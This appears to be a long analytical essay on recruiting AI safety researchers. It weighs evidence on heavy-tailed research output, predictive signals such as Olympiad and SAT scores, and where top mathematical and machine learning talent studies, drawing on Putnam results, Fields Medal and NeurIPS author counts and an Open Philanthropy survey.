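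Recruiters need to know which of these causes applies. Readers who commented on Daniel and Todd's review objected that citations and sales measure how the world received a piece of work, and reception can vary far more than quality. A funder shouldn't necessarily pay a thousand times more for the most cited scientist on a topic because that person has a thousand more citations than the runner-up. Without that scientist, the world might have waited only a few more weeks for the runner-up to make the same discovery.

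Daniel replied that the usual measures can also understate differences in impact. A researcher who helps found a field gets little credit for the later work this makes possible, and a field without established methods may reward exceptional ability more than a mature one does. AI safety may be such a field. But the citation data don't show whether this understatement is larger than the exaggeration the commenters described.

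### Why the most successful may not be the most able

Suppose that 100 scientists work in a steady field, where the ten most able receive 100 citations each and the others receive ten each. Another 100, equally able on average, work in a field prone to fashion, where ten scientists at random receive 1,000 citations each and the others receive ten each. A recruiter who wants ability should prefer the scientists with 100 citations, because they are the most able in their field, while those with 1,000 are of average ability.

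Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu developed a model of this kind in 2012. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success in the model tends to occur where success strongly reinforces itself, so early luck can overwhelm merit. Beyond some point, greater success can therefore indicate lower ability. Two older models by James March reach milder conclusions. In one, competition has already removed everyone but the highly skilled, so the remaining differences are mostly due to luck. In the other, the winners are those who took the biggest risks and happened to succeed.

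These models show what can happen, and they don't show how often it does. In science, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried in 2016 to separate luck from ability using a century of articles in the *Physical Review* journals. They treated the number of citations to a paper as the product of two factors:

citations = Q × p

Q is constant for each scientist. The luck factor p is drawn separately for each paper, from the same distribution for everyone. A scientist's career total depends on Q, p and the number of papers, N. Sinatra and colleagues fitted lognormal distributions to all three using data on 2,887 physicists with long careers, and rejected a simpler model in which all scientists had the same Q.

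In this model, luck mostly determines how well a single paper does but largely averages out over a career. Daniel and Todd conclude that careers differ mainly because of Q, and call this direct evidence that scientific performance is heavy-tailed ex ante. But in the fitted model, the 1% of scientists with the highest Q hold only 3.1% of total Q, while the top 1% by number of papers have 4.0% of the papers and the top 1% by career citations have 7.2% of the citations. Q is almost unrelated to the number of papers a scientist writes, so someone who knew only every scientist's Q in advance would pick a 1% who went on to receive about 3% of the citations.

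Q also measures more than talent. It captures whatever stays the same about a scientist from paper to paper, which could include a well-equipped laboratory, a fashionable speciality or a famous employer.

Q also can't be measured early in a career. Estimates from a scientist's first six years of publications predict Nobel prizes better than chance, and estimates from 15 years do much better. But the method counts the citations each paper has received after ten years, so even the six-year estimate takes 16 years to obtain. Predictions based on a scientist's first 20 papers are also unreliable. For about 40% of scientists who went on to publish more than 70 papers, the predicted h-index, a common summary of citations, was off by more than two standard deviations. A committee hiring a professor could use such a publication record, but student organisers have no comparable record for the people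 they recruit.

### How much a selector can capture

A recruiter has to rank people by a signal available before they produce the research, such as a test score, an interview or a place at a selective university. Suppose output is lognormal with spread s, the signal is normally distributed, and r is the correlation between the signal and the logarithm of output, with r = 0 for a useless signal and r = 1 for a perfect one.

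For a candidate whose signal is x standard deviations above the mean, expected output is proportional to e^(rsx). Predicted output is therefore also lognormal, but with spread rs instead of s. The 1% with the highest signals go on to produce a share of

Φ(rs − 2.33)

With s = 2, the 1% who turn out best produce about 37% of the total. If a selector instead picks 1% of candidates using a signal with r = 0.5, that group produces about 9%. Its members are about nine times as productive as the average candidate, but they produce only a quarter as much as the best 1%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r and for s = 0.87, which roughly matches the career citations of scientists with long careers.

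| Correlation r between signal and log output | Share produced by the chosen 1%, s = 2 | Share produced by the chosen 1%, s = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 7% |

The result depends only on the product rs, so halving the accuracy of the signal (r) has the same effect as halving the spread of output (s). The case for targeting therefore depends as much on the signal's accuracy as on how heavy the tail is.

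Daniel and Todd make the same point with a lottery. People who buy more tickets win more on average, so ticket numbers predict winnings. But expected winnings are only as unequal as the number of tickets people buy, however large the jackpot. After their review, they were slightly less confident that predictable performance is often extremely unequal. They still guessed that it is heavy-tailed for complex work such as research, though they said they based this guess more on general impressions than on the studies they had read.

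### What early signals predict

The most studied signal is a test of general mental ability, and psychologists disagree about how well it predicts performance even in ordinary jobs. Daniel and Todd collected estimates of r that range from 0.22 to 0.65, largely because researchers differ in how they correct for unreliable measurements and for missing data on people who weren't hired. If those correlations applied to the logarithm of research output with s = 2, the 1% with the highest test scores would produce 3% of the total at r = 0.22 and 15% at r = 0.65.

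Tests still distinguish between people at the very top. One study followed two groups, of 320 and 259 people, who had scored in the top 0.01% in mathematical or verbal ability before age 13. By 40, they had achieved at least as much, on average, as people from the top 1% had by 50.

The clearest evidence for a research field comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015. Their sample therefore includes contestants who never became mathematicians, whom a study of successful mathematicians would miss.

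Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. At that rate, a contestant with a perfect score of 42 would have about twice as many publications and three times as many citations as one with the average score of 16. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement best. Contestants who just reached the score for a medal did about as well later as those who just missed it, although the estimates are imprecise. This suggests that the link between scores and later achievement comes more from differences between the contestants than from opportunities that medals gave them.

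The scores predict exceptional success particularly well. Gold medallists in the school contest who earned a mathematics doctorate were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as people with doctorates from ten leading departments. Only about 0.2% of all contestants won one, so the exact ratio depends on a handful of people.

The scores predict ordinary output much less well, explaining about 8% of the variation in contestants' publications and citations (r of about 0.28). The contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, and correlations are usually lower within such a narrow group, so the scores might predict more across all teenagers. On the other hand, Olympiad problems are closer to mathematical research than most school tests are to research in any field. Agarwal and Gaule caution that a high score is not necessary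 for success, since some good mathematicians dislike contests or discover the subject late.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

Agarwal and Gaule report that contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers in mathematics and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. (These percentages are differences in logarithms; an exact conversion gives 29% and 43%.) Contestants from low-income countries were also 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, which 26% of those from rich countries did. Most of the gap arose at that stage. Among contestants who took a doctorate, the differences by country were small and mostly not statistically significant.

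Equal scores may not mean equal ability, since contestants from poorer countries might train harder for the Olympiad or enter it mainly to get into a good university. But they were less likely to have competed more than once, which is evidence against their having had more practice. Contestants from countries with stronger mathematics departments were more likely to do a doctorate at home, so weak local universities probably explain part of the difference.

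Country of birth improves predictions of output, so someone selecting only on predicted output would favour a contestant from a rich country over an equal scorer from a poor one. A funder who can pay for training or a place at a good university could instead favour the contestant from the poor country, who may have more to gain. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gap for all low- and middle-income countries would raise the contestants' total publications by 10% and citations by 17%. The same reasoning applies to able students from poor families in rich countries.

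### The distribution in AI safety

These methods are hard to apply to AI safety because the field is young. Sinatra and colleagues included only physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and hardly anyone has worked on AI safety for that long. Citation counts would also exclude safety methods that a company adopts without publishing them, and a popular paper would score highly even if nobody could use its results. The closest field in Joo and colleagues' data is computer science, but that sample counts articles in five journals, and computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences.

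Daniel and Todd list a question for further research: whether a researcher must pass some threshold of ability to have any impact at all in a field without settled questions or methods, such as parts of AI safety. If so, output would be more unequal than in physics, and a recruiter would have more reason to be selective. The recruiter would still need a way to predict who would pass the threshold.

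Kairos could estimate r for its own programmes. It already judges which participants are most promising, so it could record those judgements and compare them several years later with what all the participants went on to do, including those it rated low. It would have to give some lower-rated participants the same support as the higher-rated ones. Otherwise the higher-rated participants might do better because of the extra help, and Kairos would overestimate its ability to spot talent.

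## How concentrated quantitative talent is at selective universities

The third premise in the case for recruiting at selective universities is that able people are concentrated there. Most of the public argument about this premise has taken place on internet forums, where people have often treated two different questions as one.

### Density and national share

A university's density is the share of its students who pass some bar of ability. This can differ greatly from the share of all students passing that bar who attend the university. A tiny college that admitted only brilliant students would have a density of 100% but would teach hardly any of the country's brilliant students.

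Suppose a private university has 1,100 entrants a year and a state university has 8,000. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Private university | State university |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 1,100 | 8,000 |
| Pass a lower bar | 50%, or 550 | 8%, or 640 |
| Pass a higher bar | 5%, or 55 | 0.3%, or 24 |

The state university has more students above the lower bar, but the private university has more than twice as many above the higher one. The share of students above the lower bar is about six times as high at the private university, and the share above the higher bar is about 17 times as high. Such gaps usually widen further out in the tail, so which campus has more suitable students depends on how exceptional they need to be.

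Density matters most for choosing between campuses when an organiser's time is the main constraint. If an introductory talk drew 100 students at random, about 50 would pass the lower bar at the private university and eight at the state university. In practice, a talk about neural networks attracts people who like mathematics, and an organiser can filter further by advertising it in an honours class or asking applicants to solve a problem. The better this filtering works, the more the count matters relative to campus density.

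The choice between campus groups and other outreach, such as online courses or summer schools, depends on what share of the country's strong students attend the selective universities. Suppose 50,000 students nationally pass the lower bar each year and 1,000 pass the higher one. Ten universities like the private one would have 11% of the first group and 55% of the second. A funder who worked only on those ten campuses would miss 89% of the students above the lower bar. Those campuses could still be the best use of an organiser's time, because the other 89% might be spread over a thousand colleges.

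One German effective altruist wrote that Germany has no campus where an organiser can be sure of meeting many highly talented students, so most German members find the movement online.

### Bergman's case that most able students are elsewhere

In 2022 Aaron Bergman, a recent Georgetown graduate, argued that most students able enough for an "Ivy-tier" university (roughly the top ten in the United States) study elsewhere. Bergman had applied to five such universities and been rejected by all of them. Bergman used admission test scores as a rough measure of intelligence.

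Bergman still had access to admissions records for 2018 to 2021 applicants from a high-achieving public high school in a fairly wealthy area. Bergman picked out the applicants who scored at least 1560 out of 1600 on the SAT or 35 out of 36 on the ACT, which puts them in about the top 0.5% of test takers. Among Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT and Stanford, Yale had the highest acceptance rate for these students, at only 24%.

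To estimate how many of these very high scorers would get into at least one of the five universities if they applied to all of them, Bergman had to guess how much the five admissions decisions overlap. If each university decided independently, 57.6% would get at least one offer, about the same as with five separate 16% chances. If all five wanted the same people, anyone Yale rejected would also be rejected by the other four, and the figure would be 24%. Bergman guessed about 35%, which means all five would reject nearly two in three.

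National figures allow a rough check on the evidence from one prosperous high school, which is a poor sample of the country. About two million students in the high school class of 2025 took the SAT, so the top 0.5% is about 10,000 people. Bergman put a score of 1560 at about the 75th percentile of students at the top-ranked universities, so about a quarter of their students are in that group. MIT had 1,152 entrants in 2025, and Harvard had 1,675, according to Harvard College's *Counselor Newsletter* (2026). If the five universities average 1,500 entrants, about 1,900 of their 7,500 new students are in the top 0.5%, or 19% of the national total.

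Bergman also compared universities' published scores. At about 50 American colleges, at least a quarter of students had scored 1510 or higher, the median at Harvard and Princeton. At about 85, at least a quarter had scored 1460 or higher, as had three-quarters of Harvard students. One of these was the University of Maryland, which ranked 59th and accepted 49% of applicants, about ten times Harvard's rate. The top universities differed from the next 40 or so mainly in having fewer students with lower scores, since their best students scored only slightly higher.

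Some readers thought the conclusion trivial, since these universities have few places and there may be twice as many qualified applicants as places. Others thought SAT scores too crude to support it. One commenter estimated that about 4,500 students a year score 1570 or higher, so admissions officers have to look at other achievements, which may reveal ability the test misses. If so, able students are more concentrated at these universities than their scores suggest. One of Bergman's charts also showed Penn State with nearly the same scores as Harvard, probably because it used the University of Pennsylvania's scores by mistake.

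### Official scores at large public universities

More recent figures support Bergman on the lower bar. They come from a standard form that American universities fill in each year. The table uses MIT's *Common Data Set*, Georgia Tech's *Common Data Set 2025-2026* (2026) and the University of Michigan's form (2026). Georgia Tech and Michigan are public. The table covers students who entered in 2025, and the last three columns count only those who sent SAT scores. The maximum mathematics score is 800.

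| University | Entrants | Sent SAT scores | Mathematics score: 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | Share at 700 or above | Number at 700 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 1,152 | 951 | 780, 790, 800 | 99.8% | 949 |
| Georgia Tech | 4,071 | 3,181 | 700, 750, 790 | 75.1% | 2,388 |
| Michigan | 8,178 | 4,503 | 680, 740, 780 | 70.8% | 3,188 |

MIT has the highest density, but Michigan has more than three times as many students at 700 or above. The public universities also have more students at higher scores. At least a quarter of Michigan's 4,503 students, or about 1,130, scored 780 or more, while only 951 MIT entrants sent an SAT score. Georgia Tech has at least 795 students at 790 or above, and MIT has at most 713. At least a quarter of the MIT students who sent scores reached the maximum of 800, so the test can't separate a very good mathematics student from an extraordinary one.

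Large public universities also vary. At the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, only 12% of the students who submitted scores had 700 or more in mathematics.

Published SAT scores look higher at universities that let applicants withhold them. College Transitions, an admissions-counselling firm, reports that 54% of Harvard's entrants sent SAT scores in 2024-25, and the middle half of those entrants scored between 770 and 800 in mathematics. The next year 79% sent scores, and the range widened to 730 to 790. That is close to the 730 to 780 in Case Western Reserve University's *First-Year Student Profile 2025* (2025), although Case Western accepts 35% of applicants. Michigan recommends scores without requiring them, and only 55% of its entrants sent SAT results. If none of the others could have reached 700, the share of its entrants at that level would be 39% instead of 71%. The true figure is probably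 between the two, since some of the others sent strong ACT scores instead.

In the class of 2025, 185,306 students scored 700 or more in SAT mathematics, according to the College Board's *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025). MIT, Georgia Tech and Michigan together have about 3.5% of them. The 12 Ivy-Plus universities (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Chicago and Duke) have roughly 20,000 first-year places, so their share would be about 11% even if every entrant had scored 700 or more. These shares are slightly too high, because the College Board counts each student's latest score and universities usually report the best.

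Many high scorers attend public universities partly because they often apply close to home. A commenter on Bergman's argument described two separate sorting systems, a national one for private universities and one in each state for its public university. Georgia Tech's figures fit this. It admitted 29% of applicants from Georgia and 10% of those from other states. Two-thirds of the Georgians it admitted enrolled, compared with less than a third of the others. The commenter added that the University of Texas costs a Texan about $40,000 less than Rice, a private university in Houston, and is ten times the size. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has taught at both MIT and Texas, said that almost every year he met undergraduates at Texas whom MIT would have been glad to have.

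### Olympiad camps and the Putnam Competition

The best reply to Bergman accepts the score data but sets a higher threshold for talent. One commenter knew roughly 40 people who had attended national Olympiad training camps or reached the finals of research contests, and all but one or two were at ten or so top universities. The commenter estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 American students at any time, across four year groups, were among the best 500 in the country at something academic. Most had probably never heard of effective altruism, so groups at selective universities could grow for years before running out of such people.

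Forty acquaintances are weak evidence, because people at selective universities mostly know others who are there too. The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual six-hour exam for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico, provides a better test. In December 2025 it drew 4,335 students from 488 institutions, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). Unlike the SAT, the Putnam is hard enough to separate the best students. At least half of the entrants scored 2 or less out of 120, and the winner scored 110.

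The counts below come from the MAA's *Announcement of Winners* (2026), which lists the leading entrants by university. Because of ties, the top 500 includes 507 people, two of whom chose not to be named.

| University | In the top 100 | In the top 507 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 58 | 136 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2 | 31 |
| Yale | 3 | 19 |
| Harvard | 4 | 18 |
| Waterloo (Canada) | 1 | 18 |
| Berkeley | 2 | 16 |
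| Toronto (Canada) | 0 | 14 |
| Stanford | 5 | 12 |
| Michigan | 0 | 6 |
| Georgia Tech | 1 | 3 |

MIT also had 20 of the top 25. Michigan has more students who scored 780 or above on the SAT than MIT does, but it had nobody in the top 100. About one in 34 MIT undergraduates finished in the top 507.

The Ivy-Plus universities had 79 of the top 100 and 246 of the top 507, or 49%, but they have at most about 11% of the students who score 700 or more on the SAT. Their share of the nation's students therefore rises steeply as the cutoff rises, as in the invented example. Bergman and the commenter can both be right, because they were describing students at different points in the tail.

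But most of this concentration is at MIT. The other 11 Ivy-Plus universities had half of the remaining places in the top 100 and only 30% of those in the top 507. Carnegie Mellon, which CEA left off its list of focus universities, had more people in the top 507 than Harvard and Stanford combined. Swarthmore and Georgetown, which were on the list, had one each. A funder looking only for mathematical talent would put far more money into MIT and add Carnegie Mellon and Waterloo before several of the universities that CEA chose.

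The results are also mixed on the claim that funders should prefer large state universities to small private ones nearby. Maryland had six people in the top 507, while Johns Hopkins, its more selective private neighbour, had none among those named. But in Texas, Rice, which is private, had six, and the University of Texas at Austin had three. The whole group came from nearly 100 institutions, including two community colleges, Herkimer in New York and Tarrant County in Texas. Most had only one or two people on the list, too few for an organiser to build a group around, though an online course could reach them.

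The Putnam probably exaggerates how much mathematical ability is at MIT. Students choose whether to enter, and some universities encourage them more than others. *MIT takes top team honors in 86th Putnam Math Competition* (Kwok, 2026) reports that MIT's team has won six years in a row, and a summary on the technology news site daily.dev credits MIT's Putnam problem-solving seminar. If the seminar raises scores, some equally able students elsewhere finish lower for lack of practice. But the seminar is unlikely to explain a gap of 136 to six, and MIT's reputation in the contest also attracts students who were already good at it.

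Contest results also leave out much that a research field needs. Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad scores predict later mathematical output, but some good mathematicians dislike contests or come to the subject late. Selective universities also reward contest success in admissions, which helps explain why the winners are there. Putnam results are therefore strong evidence about where contest mathematicians study, but much weaker evidence about people who would be good at, say, designing experiments on language models.

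Olympiad contestants in other countries also tend to cluster, but often at universities where funders have done less. British contestants go mostly to Cambridge, which has been among the movement's best-supported campuses, but many of China's medallists go to Peking University, which has never been on CEA's list.

### Where prize winners took their first degrees

Other people in the debate started with exceptional achievers and looked up where they had studied. One commenter found that, of the 22 mathematicians who had won a Fields Medal since 2002, one had been an undergraduate at Harvard and the other 21 had been undergraduates outside the United States.

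Four more people won the Fields Medal in July 2026 (Duong and Sumner, *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians*, 2026). Yu Deng took a first degree at MIT, according to MIT News' *Yu Deng ’11 and Hong Wang PhD ’19 awarded Fields Medal* (2026). John Pardon studied at Princeton, Jacob Tsimerman at Toronto and Hong Wang at Peking University. The table adds all four to the commenter's count. It also shows two other counts from the same debate, which cover the 32 people who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in the 20 years or so before 2022, and 97 founders of start-ups worth at least $10 billion.

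| Place of first degree | Fields Medal, 2002 to 2026 | Turing Award | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten American universities | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Other American universities | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| Universities outside the United States | 23 | 10 | 46 |
| Total | 26 | 32 | 97 |

Three of the ten Turing winners who studied abroad were at Oxford or Cambridge, and none of the founders were.

These counts measure national or world share, and on that measure they support Bergman. In each group, most of the winners took their first degree outside the top American universities. A funder who had recruited only undergraduates at those ten universities would have missed 23 of the 26 Fields medallists.

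The top ten American universities have produced Turing winners and founders at many times the ordinary rate per student. Of the 22 Turing winners with American first degrees, 27% came from the top ten, as did 37% of the 51 American-educated founders. Ten universities with 1,500 entrants each take 15,000 students a year, less than 1% of the number who sit the SAT. The rate would still be many times the ordinary one even if their share of students was two or three times larger when these people were young. The person who compiled the figures concluded that considerable focus on top American universities made sense. The same table can also support the other side, because most of the winners and founders studied elsewhere.

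Arguing backwards from winners also can't separate a university's skill at selecting talented people from its effect on their success, since a Stanford degree might itself help a founder raise money. The numbers are also so small that the four medals awarded in 2026 raised the count for selective American universities from one to three.

The figures for Turing Award winners also reflect the admissions policies of an earlier generation, because computer scientists usually receive the award decades after graduating. Among founders under 35 who had studied in the United States, half had attended MIT or Stanford. Talent may have become more concentrated since the older founders were students, but early access to investors probably matters more for building a $10 billion company by 35 than for succeeding more slowly.

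Finally, the first degree may be the wrong stage to look at. Wang came to MIT for a doctorate, so a group that recruited only undergraduates there would have missed her. Of the Turing winners, 28% took their doctorates at a top-ten American university, while 19% took their first degrees at one. Recruiters could have found some of the Fields medallists through contests before any university did. Deng and Tsimerman both won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad while still at school, according to the Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026), and Tsimerman had a perfect score in 2004.

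## Where leading machine learning and alignment researchers studied

Authors at machine learning conferences are a larger and more recent sample than prize winners. Thousands of them publish every year in the field closest to technical AI safety, so their degrees are a better guide to where a recruiter might look. There is less evidence about researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Most of it comes from a survey of people a funder had already identified as promising.

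### The authors at NeurIPS

In 2020 MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, began the best-known count of where leading AI researchers studied and worked. It sampled authors of papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, which accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, about a fifth of those submitted. For each author, it recorded the location of their first degree, graduate study and job. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 29% of the 2019 authors had first degrees from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. But 59% worked in the United States and only 11% in China, because more than half of the Chinese graduates had moved to American institutions.

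MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the count for the 2022 conference and found that China's share of first degrees had risen to 47%. The newest count, in The Economist's 2026 article *China is winning the AI talent race*, applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 51% had earned their first degrees in China and 12% in the United States.

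The table shows the share of authors with a Chinese first degree, overall and among those working at American institutions. The 2022 figure for American institutions comes from KrASIA, a business news site that cites the Paulson Institute.

| Conference | All authors | Authors at American institutions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 29% | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 47% | 38% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 51% | about 35% |

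According to The Economist, nine of the ten universities where the most authors had studied as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua University in Beijing educated 4% of all authors. MIT, the leading American university, educated 1%, so MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley together educated at most about as many as Tsinghua.

Tsinghua enrolls about three times as many new undergraduates each year as MIT. Allowing for that, the two produce NeurIPS authors at broadly similar rates per student. On this measure, a funder choosing campuses for their density of machine learning talent would have about as much reason to choose Tsinghua as MIT. Yet Hong Kong is the only Asian university that CEA has made a focus university.

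Tsinghua's undergraduates also have less need to leave for a strong laboratory than they once did. Fortune (2025) reports that Tsinghua has produced more of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers than any other university. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Tsinghua had 332 papers at another leading AI conference, and that Zhejiang and Peking universities were also among the top four institutions by number of papers. Both counts are based on where authors worked when they wrote the papers, which can differ from where they studied.

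Publishing a paper at NeurIPS is a fairly low bar for exceptional talent, closer to a high SAT score than to a place near the top of the Putnam. MacroPolo also looked at roughly the top 2% of researchers. In its 2019 data, 35% of that group had first degrees from American universities, according to the Indian government's portal IndiaAI, compared with 20% of all the researchers it sampled. However, the 35% covers every university in the country and predates most of China's recent growth.

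India came second in this smaller group, with 12%, and none of those researchers worked in India. Many had gone to the United States. In MacroPolo's wider sample, Indian graduates made up 11% of researchers at American institutions. By 2022 about a fifth of the Indian-educated authors in that sample had stayed to work in India. MacroPolo reports first degrees by country, so its figures don't show how many of these people attended the Indian Institutes of Technology, India's most selective engineering universities.

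### Reaching researchers at graduate school

Like the Fields medallist Hong Wang, some machine learning researchers first study at an American university as doctoral students. Yang Zhilin earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he wrote widely cited papers. He returned to China in 2023 to found the AI company Moonshot.

Many people who follow this route stay in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. If such people had been recruited into AI safety during their doctorates, they could have worked on it in the United States for years.

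But fewer people now take this route. By 2025 about three in five of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China for graduate study. Fortune (2026) cites a Stanford study that found the number of AI researchers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, although more were still arriving than leaving.

Many researchers at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, never passed through an American or British university. In an update for the Hoover Institution (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 people credited on the company's seven main research papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers were in that group, so foreign experience was probably more common in the core team. The 80 researchers who had spent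 time at an American institution were the most cited.

Johnston and Zegart found that most DeepSeek authors with experience in the United States had returned to China, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that most Chinese researchers in the United States had stayed. The results differ because the studies used different kinds of samples. People who write papers for a Chinese company probably live in China, so a sample of DeepSeek authors will include many who returned and few who stayed abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who were in the United States in 2019, which gives a much better estimate of how many leave.

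The six campuses where recruiting has been most intense therefore educated only a small share of the world's machine learning researchers as undergraduates. This suggests putting more effort into recruiting graduate students. More than a third of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions have first degrees from China, so a recruiter could meet many Chinese-educated researchers in American doctoral programmes, including at universities whose undergraduates the funders have ignored. The case for moving student groups to Beijing is weaker, because foreign-funded groups might be hard to run there and many graduates would have to emigrate to take a job at an American or British safety organisation.

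Published safety research shows a similar pattern. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the organisations producing the most AI safety articles, though Carnegie Mellon was never a focus university. China ranks second among countries, but Chinese authors are less common in safety than in AI research as a whole. That comparison covers only articles with an English title or abstract. Their smaller share in safety could mean that Chinese researchers are less interested in the field, or that fewer people have tried to recruit them.

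### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy published the most detailed figures on where people in and around alignment studied. They come from a survey that two of its staff, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, ran to learn what had drawn promising people into work on the long-term future. That work covers other threats to civilisation as well as alignment, so the results are only a rough guide to where alignment researchers studied.

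The survey ran from September to November 2020 and had 217 respondents. It was open only to people Open Philanthropy invited, and Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of them were people whom the funder or its advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Rose and Zabel favoured people who had entered the field fairly recently, but their advisers knew few of the newest arrivals. Rose thinks most of the influences that respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018. Rose also warns that the survey mainly recorded success stories, because it mostly missed people who had lost interest or who might have joined but never did.

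Sixty-one percent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, as undergraduates or graduate students. Forty-four percent had attended one as undergraduates, compared with about 15% in the 2019 Effective Altruism Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement. Open Philanthropy chose the 15 by averaging two international rankings. Berkeley ranked just below them, and including it would have raised the 61% to 66%. The list also left out colleges that teach only undergraduates, such as Swarthmore.

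The graduate figures partly reflect where the jobs were. Many respondents had been graduate students at Oxford, and Open Philanthropy notes that two research centres important to the movement, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, were there. Some people may have chosen Oxford because they were already committed to the movement, rather than being recruited there.

Respondents were also more technical than students at a typical selective university. Among them, 68% had studied a STEM subject, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. The share in the wider movement was similar, at 60% to 70%, so the funder's choice of whom to invite explains little of the difference. 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one.

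MIT produced about 2.3 times as many respondents per undergraduate as Oxford or Cambridge. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, 8% at Oxford and 8% at Cambridge, but MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates, while Oxford and Cambridge had about 12,000 each. Yale's rate was close to MIT's, and the rates at Harvard and Stanford were close to those at Oxford and Cambridge.

These percentages represent about 15 people from MIT and 35 from Oxford and Cambridge together. If the respondents had been a random sample, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.2. MIT's lead is probably real within this group, but its size is very uncertain. In the 2019 Effective Altruism Survey, Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead in total numbers. Open Philanthropy suggested that the difference might come from its stricter selection, its focus on the long-term future, or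 whom its staff happened to know, but could not tell which.

### Why a field resembles the places it recruited

Suppose two universities each have 100 students who would make excellent alignment researchers. A funder pays for a group at one, and 20 of its 100 join the field. Nobody recruits at the other, where four students find the field on their own. Five-sixths of the new researchers come from the first university, so the funder could easily conclude that it has more talented students. If the funder expanded that group as a result, the next count would be even more lopsided.

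The number of people from a university who appear in a survey like Open Philanthropy's depends on four things:

respondents = students × t × c × v

Here t is the share of students who would be good at the work, c is the chance that such a student hears about the field and joins it, and v is the chance that the funder then notices them, invites them and gets a reply. The third premise of the recruiting argument is about t, but the survey measures only the product of t, c and v. The movement's own recruiting has raised c at the universities where it has worked longest.

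The funder's judgement affects v. A grantmaker who considers an Oxford or MIT degree a sign of promise will invite more people who have one, and the survey will then show that promising people tend to have such degrees. Even a grantmaker who ignored degrees would know more people from universities with large groups and research centres nearby. The advisers could miss an equally good researcher in São Paulo or Warsaw because they had never met.

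The comparison with the wider movement deals with part of this problem. Nearly everyone who answered the Effective Altruism Survey had already found the movement, so differences in how many students heard about it matter less. If that survey represents the movement, and Open Philanthropy drew its respondents from the same pool, a member who had been an undergraduate at a top-15 university was about 4.5 times as likely as any other member to be in the funder's sample:

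(0.44 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (0.56 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 4.5

This is better evidence for the recruiters' argument than the 44% figure alone, because a larger share of top students in the movement as a whole can't explain it. But it still reflects the funder's preferences and contacts as well as ability. It may also reflect the quality of the groups, since a good organiser who keeps members engaged for three years will produce more people worth inviting.

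Heavy recruiting is unlikely to explain MIT's results. Its student group was not among the four that respondents credited most, and Rose named MIT as a place where a group might achieve more. If MIT students were still about twice as likely as Oxford and Cambridge students to end up in the sample, the reason may be MIT's concentration of mathematical talent, or that its students were more likely to find the ideas online or through friends in the technology industry.

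Comparing alignment researchers with NeurIPS authors is a further check, because no single funder recruited the NeurIPS authors. MIT graduates made up about 7% of Open Philanthropy's survey respondents but 1% of NeurIPS authors in 2025. Much of this gap probably exists because Open Philanthropy chose its respondents from networks that included few people educated in China. Among NeurIPS authors with American first degrees, MIT's share is around 8%, close to its share of the survey. So MIT may not be especially over-represented compared with other American universities, while the alignment field as a whole lacks people from the countries where most machine learning researchers now begin.

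The staff of large AI companies are no better a guide to where talent lies. *New ranking*, an aggregator's summary of online profiles collected by workforce.ai, ranks Stanford far ahead among the universities OpenAI employees attended, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. But Stanford and Berkeley are both close to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and the ranking covers employees in general, many of whom do no research.

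### Comparing applicants from different universities

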